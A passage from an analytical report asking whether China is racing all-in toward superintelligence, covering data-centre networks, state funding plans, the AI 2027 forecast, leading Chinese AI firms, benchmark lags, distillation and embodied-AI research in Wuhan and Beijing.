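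As a rough illustration, if a model has 100 billion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes up two bytes, each site would have to send 200 gigabytes at every step. Over a long-distance line that carries 400 gigabits a second, this takes four seconds, which may be as long as the step's calculations. Delay is also a problem, because large models do not fit on one chip and chips have to pass partial results to each other hundreds of times within a step. China Mobile's network in Hubei has a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the national hubs. If 400 exchanges in a step each took that long, they would add another four seconds. Delays inside a cluster are typically measured in millionths of a second.

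Engineers can get around part of this by keeping the most frequent exchanges inside each site, or by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compare results. Google DeepMind researchers published a method for the second approach, DiLoCo, in 2023, and in tests on small models it cut communication by a factor of 500. Google also trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using its own fast connections. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines on three continents, but it had 10 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's V3 from the same year.

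Distance is therefore not an absolute barrier, and China is trying to overcome it. In December 2025 it activated a test network that links computing centres across 1,243 miles. Introl, a data-centre services company, reports in *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* that the network is 98 per cent as efficient as a single data centre. This may be true for some kinds of work, but the figure means little without knowing how large a model the centres were training and how often they had to exchange results. An experimental network is also likely to have better lines than an ordinary data centre.

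Some newer training methods are easier to spread across data centres. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it does. Distant data centres can run the attempts while one central cluster updates the model. Distant centres can also produce artificial training data or serve a company's customers, which leaves more of its main cluster free for research. The national network could help a frontier project in these ways, but for the largest training runs the developers would still want a big cluster of their own, or a few sites with exceptionally good links.

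China is building some big clusters. At the July conference, state-backed Sugon announced one with 100,000 accelerators (AI chips), made entirely with domestic technology, and the government says a cluster of this kind is now in operation. Huawei's Atlas 950 system can link up to 8,192 chips so that they work like a single computer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). China Mobile is building sites that will use about a gigawatt of power, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Envision, a private energy company, has announced 5 gigawatts of computing centres in the desert by 2030, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

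These projects are more relevant to a race than the national network is, because a site of that size could be used to train a frontier model. But they belong to different companies, and a telecom firm like China Mobile makes money by selling services to many customers. The projects show that China can put many chips in one place. They would be evidence of an all-in race if the government gave one laboratory priority access to several of them.

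### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. The plan was meant to join scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Discussions were at an early stage, and the details could change.

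This is the closest thing to a centrally funded AI megaproject that anyone has reported in China. State companies would build it with state money, and Bloomberg describes an ambition to overtake the United States in AI. But the network's stated purposes, which include helping to spread AI in healthcare, transport and city management, are less like those of a race to superintelligence. It was also unclear how the network would work with the private data centres of companies like Alibaba, which train many of China's best models.

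The 80 per cent rule also suggests that speed is not Beijing's only priority. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, although none had been shipped by June. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would have good reason to buy as many as it could, but Beijing apparently preferred to reserve most of the market for Chinese suppliers. That could still be sensible preparation for a long contest, because Washington can block the sales at any time.

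The consultancy Trivium China replied the next day, in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), that the number dated from January 2025, when the NDRC and two other agencies published guidelines on data infrastructure. At the launch, officials predicted total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. The number may be even older, since the 400 billion yuan a year that BTW Media gave for East Data, West Compute also comes to 2 trillion over five years.

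Trivium is probably right that Bloomberg's headline figure did not represent a sudden increase in spending, but the two figures may not cover the same things. The NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* includes a national catalogue to make data easier to find and use, which is very different from building AI data centres. Officials in 2025 were also predicting how much investment the programme would attract, whereas Bloomberg's sources described how the state would pay. The 80 per cent rule and the role of the telecom firms could be new even if the total is not.

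The number changed again within two months, when an NDRC spokesperson said on 31 July that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This is twice Bloomberg's figure, but the spokesperson said the money would come mainly from enterprises, with plenty of room for private investors. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the number to estimates by "relevant institutions", so it is more a forecast than a budget. The announcement also doesn't confirm the plan Bloomberg described, which included state bonds and a quota for domestic technology.

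In September the industry ministry published its own five-year plan for the communications sector. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 and AI computing capacity to reach 9,800 exaflops, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That is about four times the capacity of mid-2026. But total investment would hardly grow, since a table in the plan shows 3.7 trillion yuan for the previous five years. Spending on AI could still rise steeply if companies build fewer phone masts.

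### How much money is it?

Over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion. Trivium expects the big American cloud companies to spend $760 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly 13 times as much. The table compares all the Chinese figures with that $760 billion.

| Chinese investment over five years | What it covers | Average per year | Share of $760 billion |
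|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan (Bloomberg) | State-led network of data centres | $59 billion | 8% |
| 3.8 trillion yuan (eHangzhou) | Information infrastructure | $113 billion | 15% |
| 4 trillion yuan (Xinhua) | Computing networks, mainly paid for by enterprises | $118 billion | 16% |
| At least 5 trillion yuan (Bloomberg) | State-led network plus faster communications and the power grid | $147 billion | 19% |

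The comparison understates China's effort, even if Trivium calls the 2 trillion yuan "peanuts". Bloomberg's figure excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Introl cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's top internet firms would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, and including that would raise the Chinese share from 8 to about 17 per cent. A dollar also buys more in China, where labour, components and construction are cheaper. The American total includes investments that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and covers one exceptional year, while the Chinese figure is a five-year average. These adjustments are unlikely to close the gap.

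A bigger problem is that the American money is private, so this comparison shows how much computing power each country may end up with, but not how high a priority AI is for either government. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP is a better guide to priorities. For China, that share would be about 540 billion yuan a year. The plan Bloomberg reported would reach roughly three-quarters of that amount, and the NDRC's forecast is well above it.

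By this measure, the sums are large enough for an all-in race, which is a point against the sceptics. But the spending lacks a single goal like that of the Manhattan Project, which was to build one weapon. The computing network is one of six networks in a programme to increase domestic demand and steady the economy. The others include water supply, logistics and underground pipes. The NDRC expects pipes to receive about 5 trillion yuan by 2030, more than computing.

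### A forecast that China would centralise

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes what an all-in Chinese effort would look like and gives a date for it.

The scenario AI 2027 titles its mid-2026 chapter "China Wakes Up". Until then, China's leader has preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, and a chip shortage has held back Chinese laboratories. Then he "finally commits fully to the big AI push" and "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research". The leading company, called DeepCent, becomes the centre of a collective that shares data, methods and computing power. China builds a "Centralized Development Zone" (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power station. The collective now uses nearly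 half the country's computing power for AI, and "over 80% of new chips are directed to the CDZ".

| Forecast for mid-2026 | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state starts to nationalise AI research | The developers Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes in state-funded projects |
| One collective uses almost half of China's computing power | Officials are still building a system to share out capacity among many users |
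| Over 80% of new chips go to one site | Qingyang, one of the fastest-growing hubs, plans to add about 90 exaflops in 2026, against national growth of about 1,400 in the year to June |
| The zone has power for the world's largest cluster, and will hold millions of chips | The largest domestic cluster announced in July has 100,000 accelerators |

The most telling comparison is in the third row, where Qingyang's planned growth is only about 6 per cent of what China added in a year. For the forecast to be right, another site would have to be receiving more than ten times as many chips as Qingyang without appearing in the public figures.

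The forecast was wrong about mid-2026, but it may only have been early. When the writers graded their predictions for 2025, they found that AI progress on the measures they could count had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, according to Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026). If everything slowed down equally, China would wake up around March 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, had already put the awakening at about early 2027 in his summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. But a Chinese leader's decisions need not follow the pace of AI research. China's policy still fits the scenario's description of the leader before he changes his mind, when he prefers factories to software, better than its description of him afterwards.

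China could also change course quickly. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, warns that market data can understate what the Chinese state can mobilise. Its example is a 1,287-mile power line from Sichuan to Jiangsu, which China finished in under three years. An American line a little over half as long took more than 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. The Chinese government also made eastern provinces buy the western electricity.

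Beijing would be better prepared for such a change now than it was in early 2025. It has a live record of most of the country's computing power, state telecom firms that run large data centres, and apparently a veto over many new ones. But chips in distant data centres can't be pooled the way electricity from distant power plants can. To build one huge training cluster from the existing hubs, the government would have to move the chips and take them away from the companies that use them.

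## Are Chinese companies racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies hold much of the computing power that Beijing would need for an all-in effort, and some of them openly say they want AGI or superintelligence. If anyone in China is racing to superintelligence, it is probably a few of these companies. The six that matter most are the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

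### What the companies want

DeepSeek comes closest to having AGI as its only goal. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). In May 2026 he repeatedly told investors that he was committed to AGI. According to a source in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang wanted to do anything that would make the company's models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. In June he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). DeepSeek, which released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, sells access to its models cheaply and gives the weights away.

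Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone further than Liang. In September 2025, at his company's cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou, he called AGI a certainty and only a starting point. He said the "ultimate goal" (终极目标) was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people in every respect. He expected AI to reach it in three stages, first learning from humans, then acting on their behalf, and finally improving itself. He thought the industry had reached the second stage but gave no date for the third.

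Wu was also talking to customers, and Alibaba owns China's biggest cloud business. He told them that large models would become the next operating system and that perhaps five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide. Alibaba had already promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add more. The original promise averages about 127 billion yuan a year, nearly a quarter of what China would have to spend annually to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but much of it pays for ordinary cloud services. Alibaba built its reputation among developers with open-weight Qwen models, but it did not release the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in November 2026, according to Bloomberg.

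Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, defended the pursuit of AGI in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted. He quoted his company's chatbot, Kimi, as saying that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the proceedings, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its Kimi models, and investors valued it at $30 billion in June. Alibaba and Tencent both fund the company and compete with it, according to a profile by Wei Bing of the Chinese news outlet LatePost, which Zhou (2026) republished in English in *The Thirty-Something Coup*. Moonshot released its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026.

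Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of research at Tsinghua in 2019. Its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, says AGI needs long-term investment and will not bring quick wins. For now, the company mainly serves state customers. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June its market value was $95 billion, more than DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight models. All four of its 2026 entries are from Zhipu or Moonshot, and the last is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August.

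The other two internet groups talk less about AGI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a research programme, Seed Edge, in early 2025 to work on long-term AGI questions, but its most visible product is Doubao, a popular chatbot. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to invest 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, about half of it in advanced chips. Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its AI research. At AGI-Next, Yao said Tencent was by nature a consumer-products company and would think about how to make AI more valuable to users.

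Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions and describes most Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products, such as cars, robots and a ByteDance phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Qian writes in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is often just a business buzzword in China. For example, Shanghai has a bar called AGI Bar. A Chinese wiki called "Way to AGI" had attracted over 2 million visitors by September 2025, but only two of its hundreds of documents discussed AGI as a concept.

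Qian also wrote that DeepSeek and Zhipu were the only Chinese AI start-ups openly interested in AGI. Yang's speech a few months later suggests that this count was too low. The leaders of at least four of the six companies have now named AGI or superintelligence as a goal. But we can't tell from their statements how much profit or market share any of the companies would give up to get there first.

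### What they told each other in January 2026

The discussion at AGI-Next is useful because the speakers were mostly addressing other Chinese researchers. The moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 per cent and called even that "very optimistic".

Lin's reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said that American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. Alibaba, he said, used most of its own to meet commitments to customers. Its chief executive had named superintelligence as the ultimate goal four months earlier, but a company in an all-in race would presumably delay serving customers to free computing power for research.

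Tang warned against taking too much comfort from China's success with open-weight models. He said most of the best American models are closed, and the real gap "might still be widening". Yao was more hopeful, because Chinese teams can quickly reproduce and often improve a method once someone has shown it works. He said China still needed its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, as well as more business customers willing to pay and more researchers willing to take risks on unproven ideas. When the moderator asked which company would probably discover the next major approach to AI, Yao chose OpenAI.

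The speakers had some reason to be gloomy in public. Tang suggested that the government could help researchers find more time for real innovation, and the moderator ended by calling for more capital and computing power for China's "AGI industry". These appeals would be odd if the state were already fully backing these companies.

### AI that improves itself

The dominance doctrine starts with AI taking over AI research, so what Chinese researchers say about self-improvement is a good test of whether they take the idea of a decisive lead seriously. At AGI-Next, Yao said self-improvement was already happening in a limited way, since Anthropic's Claude had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project. However, he expected it to be gradual, without a sudden leap.

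Interest in recursive self-improvement grew during the year. By June, after Anthropic said that its Mythos model was getting closer to "recursive self-improvement", Chinese developers were trying to catch up, according to *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out a five-stage path to AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). In November, Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

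Chinese researchers therefore take the first step of the dominance doctrine seriously, and Brookings' description of companies as focused on efficiency and gadgets is incomplete. But writing about self-improvement doesn't require the large amount of computing power needed to test it. The researchers also published their five stages openly, which a secret program like the Manhattan Project would not have done.

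### How far behind are they?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

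The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it depends on when one measures it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but 52 days if measured to the model's launch on 23 October.

Other researchers have measured different skills. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity in *The Epoch Brief*.

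| Estimate | What it measures | How far the best open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

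The October figure for cybersecurity is based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The figure may already be out of date because it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

All five estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but they are still a fair guide because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

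The gap has probably narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI estimated in earlier tests. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for such work.

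However, test scores may overstate these models' abilities. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and writing short reports, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

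### Why public models understate the American lead

Comparisons of public models measure the time between releases, but a race depends on what each laboratory can already do. A company may test a new model for weeks or months before selling it, and its researchers can use the model during that time. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models.

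In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. Raschka's chart counts only models that the public can use, so it would not show Anthropic's jump until the company sold a comparable model to everyone.

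If AI speeds up AI research, this hidden part of the lead matters most, because the best internal model helps to build the next one. Chinese companies could also be holding models back, but they have less computing power to train models they do not sell, and start-ups such as Moonshot attract users by releasing what they have. The real gap is therefore probably longer than three months, though public data can't show how much longer.

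### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one reason to doubt that a small gap shows Chinese companies are making almost as great an effort as their American rivals. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Learning from these worked examples is much cheaper than working out how to produce them by trial and error. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

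American companies object when competitors train models on their models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity.

If these accusations are right, the American companies have in effect paid part of the cost of Chinese models, so a three-month lag is weaker evidence of how much the Chinese companies spent. Distillation is also more useful for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it, because the leader's answers contain little about problems that the leader cannot yet solve.

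Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation for China's progress, since Chinese laboratories publish technical reports with real innovations, some of which American AI leaders have praised. A Chinese engineer in Afra Wang's *Topology of "China AI"* (2025) mocks the belief that all Chinese innovation is theft as "copeism", a story that Americans tell themselves for comfort. But innovation also makes capability a weaker sign of effort, because a company that gets more out of each chip can stay close to the frontier with fewer chips. Whether a company relies on distillation or innovation, its spending and chips are a better measure of its effort than its test scores.

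### Do the companies act for the state?

The state is investing more in these companies, though from a low base in DeepSeek's case. Investors had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but Liang became the largest backer. By early November 2026 DeepSeek had raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including big technology companies and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Zhipu had already taken about 1.8 billion yuan from local state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, Reuters reported in March 2025. A state shareholder may want influence over research, or it may just want a good investment or a new office in its city.

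Beijing also controls which chatbots reach the Chinese public. Under rules from 2023, a company must first pass a security assessment, which covers forbidden political content, and register its model. Leaders also influence companies through meetings. In February 2025, weeks after meeting Premier Li Qiang, Liang joined other entrepreneurs at a televised symposium with Xi Jinping. Such an invitation brings prestige and makes it harder to ignore official wishes, but entrepreneurs from many industries attended.

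The limits on travel are more unusual. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Officials also take an interest in who buys Chinese AI companies. Xiao Hong sold his AI agent company, Manus, to Meta and bought it back eight months later. Wei's profile presents him as preferring to compete with Meta, but China's commerce ministry had also announced in January 2026 that it was investigating the sale.

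On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the ministry issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

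The easier terms for open-source exports are further evidence against an all-in race. But the draft would give officials a control that they could tighten later. A ban on releasing the best models' weights would be a clear sign that Beijing's view had changed.

Most of these powers let the state stop something, such as a trip, a sale or a product launch. They don't let it tell a company what to research or give one laboratory the use of another's chips. The engineer in Wang's interview describes the government mainly as a coordinator, negotiating with groups that would otherwise each look after their own interests and then giving them a common direction. He and Wang regard DeepSeek as an outlier, and Wang says it did not come out of a planned economy.

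### Can companies race without the state?

One could object that the state's intentions hardly matter. Founders like Liang may not need a Manhattan Project to reach the frontier, since their American rivals got there without one. OpenAI and Anthropic have to respond to a rival that is three months behind, whatever the Politburo thinks about superintelligence. And if a Chinese company made a breakthrough, the state already has enough power over it to take control quickly.

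This is a good argument that there is a race between companies, and DeepSeek may be racing for AGI even in the strict sense that the goal drives its main decisions. But the race is not all-in, because the companies lack the resources. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba originally planned to spend about $19 billion a year, and ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion in 2026. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two funding rounds, which will probably have to last several years.

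The gap in chips is also large. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot relies partly on chips in other countries. China's share is split among competing companies that have customers to serve, and the state, which alone could combine it, has not done so.

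Resources would matter less if somebody found a way to make models more intelligent with far fewer of them. Lin raised this possibility at AGI-Next, arguing that having few chips forces Chinese teams to design their algorithms and hardware together, which richer companies have little reason to do. He had already taken this into account in his estimate of 20 per cent.

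## Could China be pursuing general AI by another route or in secret?

A search for giant training clusters would miss an effort that needed few chips, or one that the state had hidden well. William Hannas, a former CIA analyst, and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have made the best case for the first possibility.

### The case for other paths

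Embodied AI learns by acting in the world through a robot, a car or a character in a simulation, whereas language models learn from text, pictures and other descriptions of the world. An embodied system tries something, perceives what happens and adjusts. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many leading Chinese scientists consider this the best route to AGI, and perhaps the only one. In theory, an embodied system never runs out of data, can pass what it learns to other machines, and makes up fewer facts because feedback from the world corrects its errors.

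Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to general AI: models built on big data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation, which means copying how a biological brain works. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, has proposed building a virtual brain and linking it to human brains.

Official documents give these ideas some support. A national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages that end with AGI (G5). In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation invited proposals on "humanlike" learning through interaction with the environment. Embodied AI entered the premier's work report in March 2025. Like Jamestown, CSET concludes that applications and AGI are parts of one strategy.

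CSET shows convincingly that belief in embodied AI is common among Chinese scientists. It is less clear that this belief explains the government's spending. MERICS (2026) traces the interest in embodied AI to a labour shortage, rising wages and the wish to keep whole industries in China, and lists AGI as a possible benefit. Hannas and colleagues themselves say it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will just produce better robots. They counted academic papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025, and Tsinghua University came first with 43. The search probably missed work that used other terms, but 43 papers in less than four years doesn't suggest that the university has dropped everything else.

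### Wuhan

CSET's main example is Wuhan, a large city in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as a test bed for AGI that Beijing plans to extend to the whole country. Two groups in the city's East Lake high-tech zone run the work.

The first consists of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone itself. In May 2021 they announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", and a computing centre opened the same month. That December the institute launched a laboratory, Wuhan AI Research, with a planned staff of 200. The partners develop Zidong Taichu, a model that handles images and other media as well as text. By September 2024 the computing centre was serving 300 companies and had helped produce more than 200 applications. This part of the project looks much like AI Plus, and "general" in the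 platform's name could just mean "general-purpose".

The second group is more unusual. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a Wuhan institute whose chief scientist is Song-Chun Zhu, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Wuhan institute set out to build a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a virtual city populated by AI agents. The developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services, give the agents values and motives, and let them interact. Officials could test a policy in the simulation before trying it on real people. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it would help manage megacities, for example by monitoring population flows and giving early warnings. In March 2025 one of his colleagues described a virtual society of millions of people.

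CSET thinks the AI will learn from the city as well as help to run it. Zhu's team wants its systems to understand people's intentions and social rules, which are hard to learn from text. In CSET's account, the AI would watch how people behave, suggest improvements, see the results and become more intelligent.

In September 2025 the journal *Science* carried a feature on the project, which the institute's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reproduces. By then the team had expanded the simulator to recreate 200 square miles around the zone, with simulated households, businesses and public institutions, to improve city planning and emergency response. It had also staged experiments on how communities grow into cities and civilisations. Zhu's institutes had supported an earlier *Science* feature, *AI gets a mind of its own*, so such coverage is not an independent test. To support CSET's argument,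 the team would need to show that operating in the virtual city made an agent better at unrelated tasks.

Huxiu, a Chinese business site, summarises criticism by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, who says simulations based on language models are hard to reproduce and tend towards stereotypes. Safety training also makes the models too mild, so they understate how much people panic in a disaster. An AI that learned about society from such virtual people might misjudge how real people behave.

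The evidence for a national rollout is thin. CSET quotes Wuhan AI Research's slogan about "serving the whole country", but many local institutes would say the same. CSET also cites a simulator from Tsinghua as a sign that Wuhan is the forerunner of a national effort. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents that simulator as a tool for social science. A Chinese review, *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, lists its possible uses as testing policies, anticipating public opinion and governing cities. These uses would appeal to a Party worried about stability whether or not they led to AGI.

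Wuhan has not received an unusually large share of computing power either. Its AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. CSET expected the whole city to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025 and called this China's highest municipal concentration, but Beijing and Qingyang both had far more by the end of that year.

### The Beijing institute

Zhu's Beijing institute, BIGAI, is a non-profit affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua and others. It calls its approach "small data, big tasks". The institute wants to build an AI that learns many things from a few examples, as a child does, rather than from the vast amount of text a language model needs.

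Its main creation is Tong Tong, a digital girl who lives in a simulation. Zhu described her upbringing in a television interview that Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* transcribes. She started in a small room with toys on a table and learned to pick them up and stack them. The team then gave her a larger room to walk around in, a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, parents and grandparents, a younger brother and a kindergarten. Later she had to go back and forth between people in a virtual town to work out who was responsible for a stray cat.

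The theory behind Tong Tong has three parts, which the team calls C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers abilities such as perception, language and movement. V is a system of values, and is the main difference between her and a chatbot. A chatbot normally waits for a user to give it a task, but Zhu says in *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICLR, that Tong Tong's own desires and goals generate her plans.

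The institute presented version 3.0 in March 2026, along with Tongnao, software that connects such agents to physical robots. Tencent Technology interviewed Zhu that July and reported that the team rated some of Tong Tong's abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old, based on its own tests, and had not yet found a way to make money from the work. By then, language models had advanced much further, at least in fields such as programming.

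Zhu still insists that larger language models will not lead to AGI. He says chips matter but are not the only bottleneck, and that cities can waste money on computing centres without a good use for them. He also complains that investors chase quick returns, which makes it hard to find support for original research that needs five or ten years. Scientists everywhere make this complaint, but Zhu would have less reason to make it if the leadership had made his approach a national priority.

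### Many paths, little money

China funds a great deal of research, so funding alone doesn't show that a project is a priority. CSET is right that China backs several approaches, but this has more than one possible explanation. It doesn't rule out a race, since the Manhattan Project also pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. But the Americans built huge plants for those methods before they knew which would work best, whereas Tong Tong and the Wuhan simulator are research projects. Modest support for several approaches suggests a government that doesn't know which will succeed and can wait to find out.

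China is also pursuing other routes to general AI openly. In June 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled Physis-v0.1, which it described as the first general world model, according to CGTN (2026). Google DeepMind and other Western laboratories work on world models too.

CSET's argument exposes a gap in the test of resources. If "small data" worked, a Chinese laboratory might reach AGI with a few thousand chips and no national mobilisation. This would greatly surprise Washington, but it would not mean that China had been in an all-in race.

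### Does using AI make it more general?

A related argument is that AI Plus is itself a route to AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu made a version of it in his 2025 speech on superintelligence, quoted by CSET, when he predicted that models would improve through "feedback loops with real-world results". Wide use could help improve models by supplying data, revenue or engineering experience.

The evidence on data is strongest for robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind and academic laboratories pooled data from 22 types of robot, and a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than models built for particular robots. Data from one type of robot can therefore help another perform better. In China, two companies and the East Lake zone are creating what they say will be the country's largest centre for collecting robot data. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*,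 report that provinces are funding systems that learn from workers on factory floors. They say that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI.

But if companies have to build special centres to collect data, ordinary use probably does not yet supply enough. Much of the data from AI Plus is narrow. Records from a steel furnace help a model run steel furnaces but probably do little to improve its mathematics. Data from chatbots and coding tools should be more useful, because people use them for many kinds of problems, but companies would offer those tools without a government programme.

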